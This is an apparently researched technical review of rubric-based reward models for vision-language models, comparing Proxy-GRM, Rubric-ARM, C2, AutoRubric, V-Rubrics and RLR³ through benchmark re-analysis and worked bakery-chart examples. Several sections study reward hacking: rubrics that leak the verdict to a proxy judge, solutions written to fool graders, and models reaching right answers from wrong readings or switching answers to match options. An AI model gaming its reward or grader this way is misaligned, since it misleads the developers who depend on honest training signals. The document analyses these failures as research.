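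| Training | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | MM-RLHF-Reward Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 69.53 | 85.18 | 79.41 |
| Plus reinforcement learning, no proxy | 72.17 | 85.28 | 80.59 or 82.94 |
| Plus reinforcement learning with proxy | 75.22 | 85.62 | 82.94 |

On VL-RewardBench, the proxy adds 3.05 points, or 38 of 1,247 pairs. On Multimodal RewardBench it adds 0.34 points, about 17 of 5,000 pairs.

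The Proxy-GRM paper gives two different scores for the model without the proxy on MM-RLHF-Reward Bench, which comes from *MM-RLHF* (2025). The summary table gives 82.94%, which would mean the proxy adds nothing, and the detailed table gives 80.59%. The detailed table is probably right, since its results by category add up to 137 correct answers out of 170, which is 80.59%. With the proxy, the model gets 141 right, a gain of four pairs, each worth 0.59 points.

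The VL-RewardBench categories show where the 38 pairs come from. The pair counts in the headings are those that fit the published percentages.

| Training | General (482) | Hallucination (448) | Reasoning (317) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 57.26 | 87.50 | 62.78 |
| Plus reinforcement learning, no proxy | 61.83 | 92.41 | 59.31 |
| Plus reinforcement learning with proxy | 68.46 | 93.08 | 60.25 |

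Hallucination pairs test whether a judge notices that an answer describes something absent from the picture, like the biscuits. Proxy-GRM is very good at these, and Qiu and colleagues suggest that training with the proxy makes its criteria especially sensitive to such errors. But it scored 92.41% on these pairs without the proxy, and adding the proxy gained only three more correct pairs. Of the 38 gained overall, 32 are in the general category.

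The training data is a more likely explanation for the high hallucination score. One of the four collections is RLAIF-V, whose pairs were built to reduce hallucination. *BaseReward* (2025) reports that a scalar reward model, which writes no criteria, reaches 92.4% on VL-RewardBench's hallucination pairs when trained on RLAIF-V alone.

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, report scores on the same benchmark that fit about 180 general pairs and 750 hallucination pairs. About 300 hallucination pairs therefore seem to be counted as general in Qiu and colleagues' results, so some of the proxy's gain on "general" pairs may concern hallucination.

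Proxy-GRM is weak on reasoning. Reinforcement learning without the proxy reduced the number of correct reasoning pairs from 199 to 188, and adding the proxy raised it only to 191. A criterion such as "the calculation must be correct" is sound, but it doesn't enable a 7-billion-parameter model to do the calculation.

Qiu and colleagues describe their results as state of the art on all three benchmarks, but their tables leave out BaseReward, a scalar reward model that came out six months earlier and also builds on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. BaseReward scores 82.16% on VL-RewardBench and 91.76% on MM-RLHF-Reward Bench. Proxy-GRM beats it only on Multimodal RewardBench, by 85.62% to 72.8%, and supervised training on 10,000 of the teacher's examples had already produced nearly all of that lead.

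The claim of data efficiency is better supported. BaseReward trained on 2.8 million pairs, 56 times as many as the 50,000 used to train Proxy-GRM and its proxy. But a pair with a worked assessment by a 235-billion-parameter model contains much more information than a pair with only a label.

Qiu and colleagues tested Proxy-GRM only as a judge. They did not use it to train a VLM, and benchmark accuracy may be a poor guide to how well that would work. Li, Fan and colleagues trained two small scoring models that were within 0.6 points of each other on Multimodal RewardBench but 6.4 points apart on VL-RewardBench's hallucination pairs. In their experiments, a reward model's benchmark accuracy also didn't predict how well it picked the best of a VLM's own answers.

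### Choosing the proxy

Qiu and colleagues repeated the training with eight proxies. Proxy-SFT is the one described above, and Proxy-RL is a version of it trained further by reinforcement learning on 10,000 more examples, with a reward only for choosing the right answer. Three are existing reward models. UnifiedReward-SFT was trained by supervision, while UnifiedReward-Think and the model described in *R1-Reward* (2025) were trained by reinforcement learning. The remaining three are Qwen models with no extra training.

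| Proxy | VL-RewardBench | MM-RLHF-Reward Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.17 | 80.59 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 72.25 | 76.47 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 73.70 | 80.59 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 74.02 | 81.76 |
| Proxy-SFT | 75.22 | 82.94 |
| Proxy-RL | 73.38 | 81.76 |
| UnifiedReward-SFT | 74.98 | 82.94 |
| UnifiedReward-Think | 73.14 | 81.18 |
| R1-Reward | 73.54 | 82.94 |

All eight beat the run without a proxy on VL-RewardBench, by 1.6 points on average. That average may be a better estimate of how much a proxy helps than the best one's 3.05-point gain, but all eight comparisons use the same baseline run, which may have scored low by chance.

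Another experiment suggests that luck affects the scores. Proxy-GRM scored 74.58% on VL-RewardBench when the proxy had learned from 2,500 examples, 75.22% with 5,000, 72.81% with 7,500 and 73.22% with 10,000. Qiu and colleagues suspect that larger sets bring in more ambiguous examples. But they don't describe sorting the examples by difficulty, and without sorting, the extra ones should be no more ambiguous than the first 5,000. Ordinary variation between training runs would also explain the pattern. Qiu and colleagues chose 5,000 because it scored best on these same benchmarks, which biases the headline figure somewhat upward.

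Each supervised proxy did better than its counterpart trained by reinforcement learning, by 23 pairs on VL-RewardBench. Qiu and colleagues think that a model rewarded only for its verdict can learn to reach the right one through an assessment that doesn't support it, which would make it an unreliable tester of rubrics. They also cite R1-Reward, whose training rewarded some of the reasoning process as well as the verdict. It did better than the other two proxies trained by reinforcement learning, but its leads of two pairs over Proxy-RL and five over UnifiedReward-Think are too small to count as evidence.

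A simpler possibility is that rewarding a proxy for correct choices teaches it to choose correctly even when the rubric is poor. It would then approve good and bad rubrics alike, so its reward would cancel within the group more often. Qiu and colleagues could check this by counting how often each proxy changes its choice between the seven rubrics for a pair. They could also give both proxies deliberately wrong rubrics to see which one follows them.

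The value of teaching a proxy to follow rubrics is uncertain too. Proxy-SFT beat the untrained Qwen model of the same size by 19 pairs, which suggests that the training helps, but UnifiedReward-SFT came within three pairs of Proxy-SFT without it. With UnifiedReward-SFT as the proxy, the reasoning score also rose to 65.62%, compared with 62.78% for supervised training alone, so reinforcement learning with a proxy doesn't have to make reasoning worse.

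The 3-billion-parameter proxy appears harmful. With it, Proxy-GRM scored lower on MM-RLHF-Reward Bench than before any reinforcement learning. Qiu and colleagues say that this proxy can't distinguish good rubrics from bad ones early in training and gives essentially random feedback. That is plausible, but Proxy-GRM got only seven fewer pairs right on that benchmark with this proxy than with no proxy, and it got one more right on VL-RewardBench.

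Qiu and colleagues also tried averaging the rewards from every pair and trio of four proxies: Proxy-SFT, UnifiedReward-SFT and the two larger Qwen models. The best combination scored 62.71% on VL-RewardBench, 12.5 points below Proxy-SFT alone. They conclude that the proxies applied different standards for a good rubric and that the averaged reward was close to noise.

Disagreement between proxies can't easily explain a fall of that size. When two proxies disagree about a rubric, their rewards of +1 and −1 average to 0, leaving only the verdict reward. Two proxies that always disagreed would therefore give the same result as the run without a proxy, which scored 72.17%. The combined runs ended far below that, and even below the 69.53% that Proxy-GRM scored before reinforcement learning. Qiu and colleagues' reward curves come from runs with one proxy each, so they don't show how often two proxies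 disagree about the same rubric. A fault in the training setup seems at least as likely a cause. Averaging reward models isn't always harmful either. In BaseReward's experiments, two models that each scored 79.9% on VL-RewardBench reached 83.4% when their scores were averaged at test time. That test involved no training, though, so the result may not apply to averaging proxy rewards during training.

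In the last experiment, on the reward formula, Qiu and colleagues tried seven schemes that change the verdict reward according to the proxy's choice. All of them did worse than simple addition, even one that seemed likely to help because it removes the awkward tie between outputs 2 and 3 in the example. That scheme drops the separate proxy term and gives 1.5 for a right verdict with a useful rubric, 0.5 for a right verdict with a useless one, and −1 for any wrong verdict.

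Their explanation is that addition keeps the two signals separate, so training can distinguish a reward earned by the verdict from one earned by the rubric. But GRPO receives only the total, and a total of 0.5 doesn't show which part failed. Some of the schemes may have done badly for a more mundane reason. According to the paper's table, one of them changes the verdict reward and then also adds the proxy term. Excluding the format reward, a right verdict with a useless rubric then totals −0.5, while a wrong verdict with a useful rubric totals 0.

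### Does the rubric give away the verdict?

Proxy-GRM sees both answers when it writes its rubric, so it can decide which is better and write criteria that lead the proxy to the same choice. For the picture of the teapot, it might write "the answer must not mention biscuits". The proxy would choose correctly and Proxy-GRM would receive the full reward, even though the criterion only restates its verdict on these two answers. The rubric would be useless for an answer that invents a spoon. ARR's check has a similar weakness, although ARR's rubric writer is told which image won, whereas Proxy-GRM has to work out the winner.

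The reward encourages rubrics that reveal Proxy-GRM's verdict whenever Proxy-GRM is more accurate than the proxy. Suppose Proxy-GRM is right on 75% of pairs, and the proxy is right on 65% when the rubric doesn't reveal the verdict. Rubrics that don't reveal it earn an average proxy reward of 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30. Rubrics that do reveal it earn 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50, if the proxy always adopts that verdict.

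If every rubric revealed the verdict, the proxy term would repeat the verdict term. The rewards would be 2.5 for a right verdict and −1.5 for a wrong one, and GRPO's adjustment would make them the same as without a proxy. So if the proxy's gain in accuracy is real, Proxy-GRM can't have revealed its verdict in every rubric from the start of training. It could still have done so in many of them, or started to later.

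A rubric can leak the verdict more subtly than by naming the biscuits. In one published example, the worse answer invents people unloading and moving items, and the rubric explicitly discourages invented actions. The question alone gives little reason to single out invented actions, so the criterion points the proxy to the worse answer's flaw, even though it sounds like a good general rule. The choice and weighting of criteria can convey a verdict without mentioning either answer.

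The examples don't help much in deciding whether this happens. Qiu and colleagues show four cases in which training without a proxy led to repetitive rubrics and the wrong verdict, while Proxy-SFT led to tidier rubrics and the right one. Their comments on the rubrics seem to depend on whether the verdict was right. They call the criterion "Contextual Awareness" informative in a case where the verdict was right, and irrelevant in one where it was wrong.

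Two controls would give clearer evidence. The first would have Proxy-GRM write the rubric from the picture and the question alone, before it sees any answers. Such a rubric can't contain a verdict, so any accuracy it adds for the proxy must come from the criteria. A drop in accuracy would be harder to interpret. It could mean that the original rubrics contained verdicts, or only that faults are hard to anticipate without seeing the answers. *RubricBench* (2026) found that judges gave less accurate verdicts with rubrics they derived from the instruction alone than with human-written ones, and extra computation at test time didn't close the gap.

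The other control is to reuse the rubric on a new pair of answers to the same question. A criterion about mentioning only visible objects would still work, but the one about biscuits would not. MM-RLHF-Reward Bench could supply some of these pairs, because it has several for the same question. R1-Reward describes the benchmark's stricter score, Acc+, as the share of questions for which a model ranks every pair correctly, and the published percentages are consistent with a total of 46 questions. Some pairs for the same question may share an answer, so a researcher would have to choose pairs that don't.

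Qiu and colleagues ran neither control. They did give the finished rubrics to judges not used in training, but each judge compared the same two answers that Proxy-GRM had seen when it wrote the rubric, so any verdict in the rubric would have been passed on to the judge. They also don't report how accurate the proxy is without a rubric, which would at least show how much the rubrics help it.

### Rubric-ARM: a writer that sees only the prompt

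Rubric-ARM, a method for text published a month before Proxy-GRM, avoids the leak because its rubric writer sees only the prompt (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*). A separate judge then receives the prompt, the rubric and both answers. Rubric-ARM comes from the team behind OpenRubrics and uses the OpenRubrics data. The rubric writer and the judge both start from Qwen3-8B and first learn from synthetic rubrics and judgements.

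After that, reinforcement learning alternates between the two:

1. The writer stays fixed and produces one rubric per prompt. The judge trains on these rubrics, with a reward for choosing the answer people preferred and another for addressing every criterion.
2. The judge stays fixed and the writer trains. A rubric earns 1 if the judge chooses the preferred answer with it and 0 if not.
3. Both steps repeat on a new part of the data.

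The second step is similar to Proxy-GRM's proxy reward, but here the writer can't tell the judge which answer to choose, because it has no access to the answers. It can still learn the labellers' tendencies, such as a liking for thorough answers, and include them in its rubrics, which is arguably what a rubric is for. Unlike in Proxy-GRM, the judge also keeps learning. It can get better at using rubrics, but the two models may also adapt to each other in ways that make the rubrics less useful to anyone else.

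Rubric-ARM averages 74.8% over ten benchmark scores, compared with 70.1% for the supervised OpenRubrics models and 58.9% for an untrained Qwen3-8B prompted to both write the rubrics and judge with them. Taking a majority vote of five judgements raises Rubric-ARM's average to 76.2%. Because the rubric writer and the judge were both trained, the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed to the 4.7-point gain over OpenRubrics. Pairing the new writer with the old judge would separate the two effects.

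When Xu and colleagues trained the writer first in each round, the average score fell to 72.4%. Most of the fall came from one benchmark, a test of precise instruction following, where the score dropped from 41.9% to 24.4%. Of the other nine scores, five fell by 1.3 to 3.5 points and four rose by up to 3.8 points. The researchers argue that an unpractised judge makes many mistakes and so gives the writer a noisy reward, and they derive a higher variance for the writer's updates than for the judge's. The 3-billion-parameter proxy may have caused problems for the same reason.

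Unlike Qiu and colleagues, they also tested their reward model, Rubric-ARM, by using it to train another model. Before this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 46.8 over a set of instruction-following and preference scores. After GRPO, it averaged 55.4 with Rubric-ARM as the reward and 52.3 with RM-R1, a reward model that generates reasoning before its judgment.

### C2: a judge that can reject a rubric

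Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) accept that some rubrics will be bad and, in *C2*, train the judge to ignore them. *C2* is also for text. Its rubric writer sees both answers, as Proxy-GRM's does, but *C2* measures a rubric's effect against the same judge without a rubric. Proxy-GRM lacks this baseline.

They first show that bad rubrics make a judge less accurate. They trained a Qwen3-8B judge by reinforcement learning on verdicts alone and tested it on 300 difficult pairs, using rubrics that the untrained Qwen3-8B had written. Its accuracy was 61.0% without a rubric, 62.4% with a randomly chosen one, 74.7% with rubrics that GPT-5 rated highly, and 49.3% with rubrics that GPT-5 rated poorly. The gap between the last two is partly due to how the rubrics were rated, because GPT-5 considered how well each one separated the preferred answer from the rejected one. But the judge clearly followed its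 rubrics, including the bad ones. Reinforcement learning on verdicts therefore doesn't always teach a judge to disregard its rubric, which is some evidence against the simpler explanation for Proxy-RL's poor results.

To make training data, Kawabata and Sugawara compute a margin for each pair:

m = log P(preferred answer) − log P(rejected answer)

The probabilities are those the judge gives to each verdict. The margin is calculated once without a rubric and once with each of 16 candidate rubrics. A rubric counts as helpful if its margin is above both zero and the margin without a rubric, and as misleading if its margin is below both.

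Suppose the judge gives the preferred answer a probability of 60% without a rubric, a margin of 0.41. A rubric that raises the probability to 80% has a margin of 1.39 and is helpful. One that lowers it to 30% has a margin of −0.85 and is misleading. One that lowers it to 55% has a margin of 0.20 and is neither helpful nor misleading. Proxy-GRM would give that last rubric a reward of +1 if the proxy picked the more likely answer, even though the rubric made the preferred answer less probable.

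For each pair, the most helpful and most misleading rubrics become training examples. The writer learns to produce rubrics like the helpful one and unlike the misleading one. The judge learns, through GRPO, to choose the preferred answer and to label the rubric as helpful or misleading. In use, if the judge labels a rubric misleading, it starts again and judges the pair without a rubric.

With Qwen3-8B, C2 scored 87.8% on RM-Bench, a test in which the worse answer often has the more attractive style. A judge trained on the same preferences without rubrics scored 81.3%. The average gain over four benchmarks was smaller, from 74.7% to 78.5%. C2 uses about two and a half times as much computation per judgement as the judge without rubrics. On one benchmark, Kawabata and Sugawara gave that judge the same amount of computation, as extra votes, and it still scored about two points lower than C2.

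Rejecting poor rubrics seems to matter more than writing better ones. When the share of poor rubrics rose from 10% to 90%, the ordinary judge's accuracy fell from 73% to 52%, while C2's fell from 76% to 70%. Replacing C2's judge with the ordinary one lowered the average score over three benchmarks by 2.3 points, while replacing its writer with the untrained model lowered it by 1.5. Leaving the misleading rubrics out of the training lowered it by 2.8. The supervised training data for Proxy-GRM's proxy included no misleading rubrics, because all of its rubrics came from cases where the teacher reached the right verdict.

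C2's baseline doesn't prevent leaks, though, and its selection rule may even favour them. The rule adds the rubric with the largest effect on the judge to the training set, and a rubric that nearly names the winner would have one of the largest effects.

Kawabata and Sugawara gave rubrics written by Qwen3-32B to a much weaker judge built on Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter language model. On JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct and the questions include mathematics and coding, the judge's accuracy rose from 35.8% to 59.2%. (A pair counts only if the judge is right in both orders, so guessing scores well below 50%.) Rubrics that the small model wrote for itself didn't help. Qwen3-32B had seen both answers when it wrote the rubrics, so it may well have worked out which one was correct and indicated it in the rubrics. It may instead have just been better at pointing out which steps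 to check, but a list of criteria doesn't normally enable a weak model to solve problems it couldn't solve before.

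## AutoRubric, V-Rubrics and RLR³: criteria for visual reasoning

Proxy-GRM's rubrics helped little on reasoning questions. AutoRubric, V-Rubrics and RLR³ write correct intermediate results into the criteria, so the judge doesn't have to work them out. All three train a VLM to answer questions about images, mostly in mathematics and science. The questions have known answers, so developers could train on the final answer alone, and each system has to outperform that approach.

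### Right answers from wrong readings

Training on the final answer usually uses GRPO with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a bar chart shows that a bakery sold 55 loaves on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday, and the question is how many more it sold on Tuesday. Solution A reads both bars correctly and answers 25. Solution B reads both bars five too high, as 60 and 35, and also answers 25. Solution C reads both bars correctly but subtracts incorrectly and answers 15.

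The first three rows below are a rubric for this question. The last four rows compare GRPO's rewards with and without the rubric, assuming it counts for half of the reward.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads Tuesday's bar as 55 | yes | no | yes |
| Reads Wednesday's bar as 30 | yes | no | yes |
| Subtracts Wednesday's figure from Tuesday's | yes | yes | yes |
| Reward for the answer alone | 1 | 1 | 0 |
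| Adjusted reward | +0.71 | +0.71 | −1.41 |
| Reward with the rubric | 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Adjusted reward | +1.34 | −0.27 | −1.07 |

If the reward depends only on the final answer, training reinforces B's misreadings as strongly as A's correct readings. Adding the rubric puts B's reward below the group's average, so training makes B less likely.

Besides making errors that cancel, a model can reach a right answer without the image's support by guessing from multiple-choice options or the wording of the question. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) reports that the visual information in models' reasoning is often wrong even when the answer is right. Corrupting that information barely changed accuracy, so the answers can't have depended on it much. In *Journey Before Destination*, Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025) measure the problem by splitting a solution into perception and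 reasoning steps and having a VLM check whether each perception step is faithful to the image.

An older remedy is a process reward model, which scores every step of a solution. These models are still weak on images. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) reports an F1 score of about 60 out of 100 for a standard one on VisualProcessBench, where people labelled 26,950 steps as correct, incorrect or neutral. *Grounding the Score* (2026) attributes this weakness to scoring each step as if the visual facts behind it were reliable. In solution B, for example, the arithmetic in "60 − 35 = 25" is correct, so such a model could accept the step even if a number had been misread from the image.

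*Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?* (2026) tests the visual facts with a method much like Proxy-GRM's proxy. The VLM writes down what it sees, and a second model that can't see the image tries to answer from those notes. The notes receive a reward if the second model answers correctly. But 60 and 35 also lead to 25, so solution B would pass. Catching it requires a record of what the bars show, which each of the three rubric systems gets from a different source.

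### AutoRubric: checkpoints from a model's own successes

AutoRubric takes its criteria from the model in training. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025) first released it as *AutoRubric-R1V*, and the version in ACL Findings 2026 has the shorter name. The aggregation has three steps:

1. Qwen2.5-VL-7B trains for one pass through the data on final answers alone, so that it solves more of the problems.
2. It then attempts each of 38,870 training problems eight times.
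3. If more than three attempts reach the right answer, a text-only language model compares those attempts and writes down the steps they share as an ordered list of checkpoints.

This produced rubrics for 67% of the problems, with an average of 3.5 checkpoints each. The other third must be mostly problems that the model rarely solves, so it gets no rubric guidance where that would help most. When every solution in a group is right, the answer reward cancels out in GRPO, but the rubric can still separate sound solutions from sloppy ones.

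During training, a 20-billion-parameter language model acts as the judge. It sees the question, the solution and the checkpoints, but not the image, and marks each checkpoint as satisfied or not. The reward for a solution is

R = λ × answer + (1 − λ) × share of checkpoints satisfied

where the answer term is 1 or 0. Jia and colleagues don't report the value of λ. The judge accepts equivalent formulas and different symbols, but a calculation has to appear explicitly to count.

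The table gives average accuracy on six benchmarks of mathematical and general reasoning. The last column gives the share of solutions to 1,000 MathVerse problems in which the final answer differed from the conclusion of the reasoning, according to GPT-4o.

| Training | Average accuracy | Inconsistent solutions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.29 | 14.7% |
| Answer reward only | 52.96 | 21.8% |
| Answer reward plus a judge with general instructions | 52.56 | not reported |
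| AutoRubric | 54.81 | 12.6% |

About three quarters of AutoRubric's 7.5-point gain comes from the answer reward. The rubric adds 1.85 points on average and improves results on all six benchmarks, with gains ranging from 0.6 points on WeMath to 3.5 on MMMU, a collection of university-level questions. When Jia and colleagues trained on about 2,100 geometry problems instead, the rubric added 1.3 points over five benchmarks.

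The third row compares specific and general criteria with the same judge, which the image generation papers don't do. Specific criteria scored 2.25 points higher. But they also include facts, such as the value of 55 for Tuesday's bar, that a judge that can't see the chart couldn't get from general instructions. The gain may therefore come more from those facts than from tailoring the criteria, and the result is hard to apply to judges that look at pictures.

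Training on answers alone made the model's reasoning noticeably less consistent, while training with AutoRubric brought inconsistency slightly below its original level. In one published example of the problem, the model calculates that z is 11, finds that 11 isn't among the options, and declares that the correct value is 12. An answer-only reward reinforces this kind of switch whenever the chosen option is correct.

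Jia and colleagues call this faithfulness, but the test compares the reasoning only with the final answer. Solution B would pass, since its reasoning and its answer both give 25. Jia and colleagues also had GPT-4o grade the reasoning for calculation errors and logical gaps. AutoRubric scored higher on that test too, but it doesn't specifically check whether the model read the image correctly.

### When successful solutions share an error

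If one attempt reaches the right answer despite a random mistake, the other attempts probably won't repeat it, so recurrence is good evidence that a step is not a random mistake. It does much less to rule out systematic errors, because the same model generates all eight attempts from the same image.

Suppose Qwen tends to read bars in this style of chart five too high. Most of its successful solutions would then contain 60 and 35, and those numbers would become checkpoints. Solution B would satisfy the whole rubric, while solution A would satisfy one checkpoint in three. With equal weight on the answer and the rubric, B would get 1 and A would get 0.67, so training would reinforce the misreading.

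The extraction prompt does include safeguards against shared errors. It tells the language model to verify every calculation, leave out a wrong one even if several solutions contain it, and return no rubric if the solutions are too contradictory. These instructions should catch shared mistakes in arithmetic or algebra, which a text model can check. They can't catch a shared misreading of the chart, because the language model never sees it and 60 − 35 matches the known answer.

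Keeping only solutions with the right answer helps because most misreadings lead to wrong answers. But this filter misses errors that don't change the answer, which are the ones the rubric is supposed to catch.

We don't know how often rubrics contain false checkpoints. Two graduate students rated 100 rubrics for relevance and correctness and gave them an average of 4.18 out of 5, but we can't work out from an average how many contained a false checkpoint. The raters' scores differed by 0.82 points on average. Jia and colleagues describe this as strong agreement, but the gap seems large on a five-point scale. It would be more useful to have people check each visual fact in a sample of rubrics against the image.

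A milder version of the problem affects correct solutions that use an unusual method. If most successful solutions to a geometry problem use similar triangles, a valid solution that uses coordinates will miss some checkpoints and receive a lower reward.

### V-Rubrics: criteria from a stronger model

*V-Rubrics* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses Gemini-3-Pro to write the criteria. For each of 50,248 examples from 17 public sources, Gemini is given the image, the question and a reference answer, and writes about seven criteria. Roughly 59% of them concern visual faithfulness (such as whether a value was read correctly from a chart), 29% concern the reasoning, and 12% concern instructions such as the answer format.

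Gemini receives the chart as input, so the smaller model's habits can't become criteria, though Gemini may misread the chart itself. Gemini can also help with problems the smaller model can't solve. The starting model failed all eight attempts on 36% of the examples, so AutoRubric would have had no successful attempts to compare for them.

Most criteria have a weight from 1 to 5. Others are "pitfalls", which describe a mistake to avoid. A solution that makes one of these mistakes loses all credit for its answer and its other criteria. If a pitfall described reading the bars from the wrong gridline, solution B would keep only a small reward for its format.

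Where ordinary GRPO rewards every word of a solution equally, V-Rubrics tries to direct the reward to the part that earned it. The judge, Qwen3-VL-235B, marks each criterion separately and quotes the sentence that decided the matter. The credit or blame for that criterion then applies from the start of the solution to the end of the quoted sentence. This stretch is the prefix, hence "prefix-localized" credit. The adjusted reward for a word at position t is

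A(t) = 0.5 × z(answer) + 0.5 × Σ ρⱼ × z(sⱼ) × Mⱼ(t)

Here z is a score after GRPO's usual adjustment within the group, sⱼ is 1 if the solution meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and ρⱼ is criterion j's share of the total weight. Mⱼ(t) is 1 up to the end of the quoted sentence and 0 afterwards.

Suppose the three bakery solutions each have one sentence for Tuesday's bar, one for Wednesday's, and one for the subtraction and the answer. With equal weights for the three criteria, the adjusted rewards come out as follows. (V-Rubrics uses a slightly different standard deviation for the answer, which hardly matters in its groups of 12.)

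| Sentence | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday's bar | +0.59 | −0.12 | −0.47 |
| Wednesday's bar | +0.47 | +0.12 | −0.59 |
| Subtraction and answer | +0.35 | +0.35 | −0.71 |

In solution C, the bad subtraction gets the largest penalty and the correct readings get smaller ones, as they should. The result for solution B is less satisfactory. Its misreading of Tuesday gets a small penalty, but its misreading of Wednesday gets a small reward, because by the second sentence the blame for Tuesday has ended and the credit for the right answer outweighs the blame for Wednesday.

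Because every stretch starts at the beginning of the solution, a mistake also reduces the credit for correct sentences before it. If a solution read Tuesday correctly and Wednesday wrongly, the Tuesday sentence would lose some credit. Tian, Li and colleagues call the method a coarse heuristic. If the judge quotes no sentence that the software can find in the solution, the criterion applies to the whole text. *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* (2026) aims to assign credit more finely, using a separate model that finds perception errors and shifts credit between individual tokens.

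### V-Rubrics against training on answers alone

Both training runs start from the same checkpoint, a Qwen3-VL-8B model fine-tuned on 874,000 worked examples, and use the same 50,248 questions. One run rewards only the final answer, and the other adds a reward based on the rubric.

| Test | Starting checkpoint | Answer only | With rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 66.78 | 68.00 | 70.56 |
| MMMU-Pro | 54.34 | 55.72 | 58.15 |
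| MMMU-Pro, question inside the image | 53.82 | 54.34 | 56.94 |
| MathVision | 55.46 | 56.71 | 58.88 |
| LogicVista | 60.63 | 60.63 | 62.42 |
| CharXiv, reasoning about charts | 48.20 | 57.00 | 56.60 |
| MathVerse, problem inside the image | 47.84 | 52.16 | 49.37 |
| Average of four general and knowledge tests | 64.93 | 66.25 | 68.04 |
| Average of seven math, chart and logic tests | 58.45 | 61.94 | 62.45 |

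The rubric helps most on the three MMMU tests, by about 2.5 points each. On the math, chart and logic tests it adds only half a point on average, and answer-only training already accounts for most of the improvement. One of the two losses is on charts. The other is on problems that the model has to read entirely from the image, and it is larger than any of the gains. Both losses are awkward for a method meant to improve visual accuracy. Tian, Li and colleagues suggest that the criteria may omit things those tests require, such as exact symbolic answers.

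The two runs also used different training settings, which alone could move scores by about a point in either direction. The answer-only run processed 480 questions per batch and made five updates from each batch, while the rubric run processed 192 and made one. Fine-tuning had already lowered the original Qwen3-VL-8B's general and knowledge average from 67.63 to 64.93 in the starting checkpoint, so the final 68.04 is only slightly better than the original model's score.

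Most of the benefit seems to come from having criteria at all. When the rubric contributed to a single reward for the whole solution, the general and knowledge average was 67.74. Scoring the criteria separately with prefix credit raised it by another 0.30, which is small for the added complexity and could easily be noise.

The paper reports benchmark accuracy and two worked examples but doesn't measure how often the reasoning agrees with the image. It therefore remains unclear whether V-Rubrics makes a model more visually faithful, as the title suggests. Uppaal and colleagues' step-by-step check could test this directly.

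### RLR³: checking values by rule

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (RLR³; Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the risk of reward hacking by giving the judge fewer decisions to make. Several leading models each draft a rubric for a question, given its image and reference answer, and another step merges the drafts, keeping what most of them agree on. The method then handles each criterion in one of two ways.

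If a criterion concerns a definite value, a language model only extracts that value from the solution, and a rule checks it against a target. For the criterion "states how many loaves the bakery sold on Tuesday", the rubric stores the target, 55, but the model isn't given it. The model extracts 60 from solution B, so the rule gives a score of 0. There are rules for text, mathematical expressions, times, lists, and boxes and points in an image. About 61% of the criteria in the grader's training data are checked this way.

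If the criterion depends on meaning, such as whether an explanation is equivalent to a reference, the same language model judges it and gives 0, 0.5 or 1. Yu and colleagues forbid having the extractor answer "true" to a complicated question and a rule then confirm that it said "true", because the extractor would be making the judgement that the rule appears to check.

The reward is a weighted sum, but failing one "essential" criterion, or only partly meeting two, reduces it to zero. "Additional" criteria only adjust the score of a solution that passes. The instructions list intermediate steps as additional, so the bar readings would probably be additional and the final answer essential. Solution C would then get nothing for its correct readings, and solution B would lose only part of its reward. AutoRubric's formula gives C a higher reward.

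To measure grading errors, Yu and colleagues wrote 1,000 bad solutions, 250 of each kind in the table. The first column shows accuracy on ordinary solutions, and the others show the percentage of criteria wrongly given credit.

| Grader | Ordinary solutions | No final answer | Irrelevant | Plausible but wrong | Written to fool the grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLR³ | 95.0 | 11.5 | 1.5 | 5.6 | 18.0 |
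| No rules, judge decides everything | 95.3 | 15.1 | 1.9 | 7.1 | 21.2 |
| Grader also sees the image | 94.9 | 14.1 | 2.1 | 6.6 | 18.7 |
| Nothing hidden from the grader | 94.6 | 15.7 | 1.9 | 7.5 | 22.4 |

The rules make no difference to ordinary solutions but reduce undeserved credit by 15% to 24%. In one example, the question is which part of a power plant uses coal and water to make steam. The solution describes a "main heat exchange vessel" at length but never names the boiler. The judge accepted the description as close enough and gave full credit, but the extractor found no answer, so the rule gave zero.

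The grader performed worse when it was shown the image. Yu and colleagues think it works out the answer from the image and then gives the solution credit for that answer. This is a reasonable argument for the text-only judges used in all three systems.

Solutions written to fool the grader still get undeserved credit on 18% of criteria. The rate is higher for rule-checked criteria (21.4%) than for judged ones (13.7%). The two groups contain different criteria, so this gap doesn't prove that rules are easier to fool, but a rule is no more reliable than the value the extractor gives it.

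For the final scores, Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B on three public datasets, once with answer rewards and once with RLR³. Before this training, the model averaged 73.5 over 15 benchmarks.

| Training data | Answer reward only | RLR³ |
|---|---|---|
| ViRL | 76.4 | 77.7 |
| OpenMMR | 76.4 | 78.1 |
| DeepVision | 77.4 | 78.2 |

The rubric accounts for between a sixth and just over a third of the total gain. For every run, Yu and colleagues picked the best of ten saved checkpoints by its score on these same benchmarks, which inflates the scores in both columns. They write that RLR³'s advantage was smallest with OpenMMR and attribute this to OpenMMR's visual puzzles, but in their table the advantage is largest there. They probably meant DeepVision, which they describe elsewhere as containing visual puzzles.

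The rules clearly reduce grading errors, but their effect on the trained model is unknown because none of these runs used a rubric scored entirely by the judge.

### Comparing the sources

| | AutoRubric | V-Rubrics | RLR³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the criteria | The model's own successes | Gemini-3-Pro | Several leading models, merged |
| Does the rubric writer see the image? | No | Yes | Yes |
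| Does the grader see the image? | No | No | No |
| Who decides whether a criterion is met? | A judge | A judge | A rule where possible, otherwise a judge |
| Average gain over answer-only training | 1.9 points | 1.8 and 0.5 points | 0.8 to 1.7 points |
| Human preferences | None | None | None |

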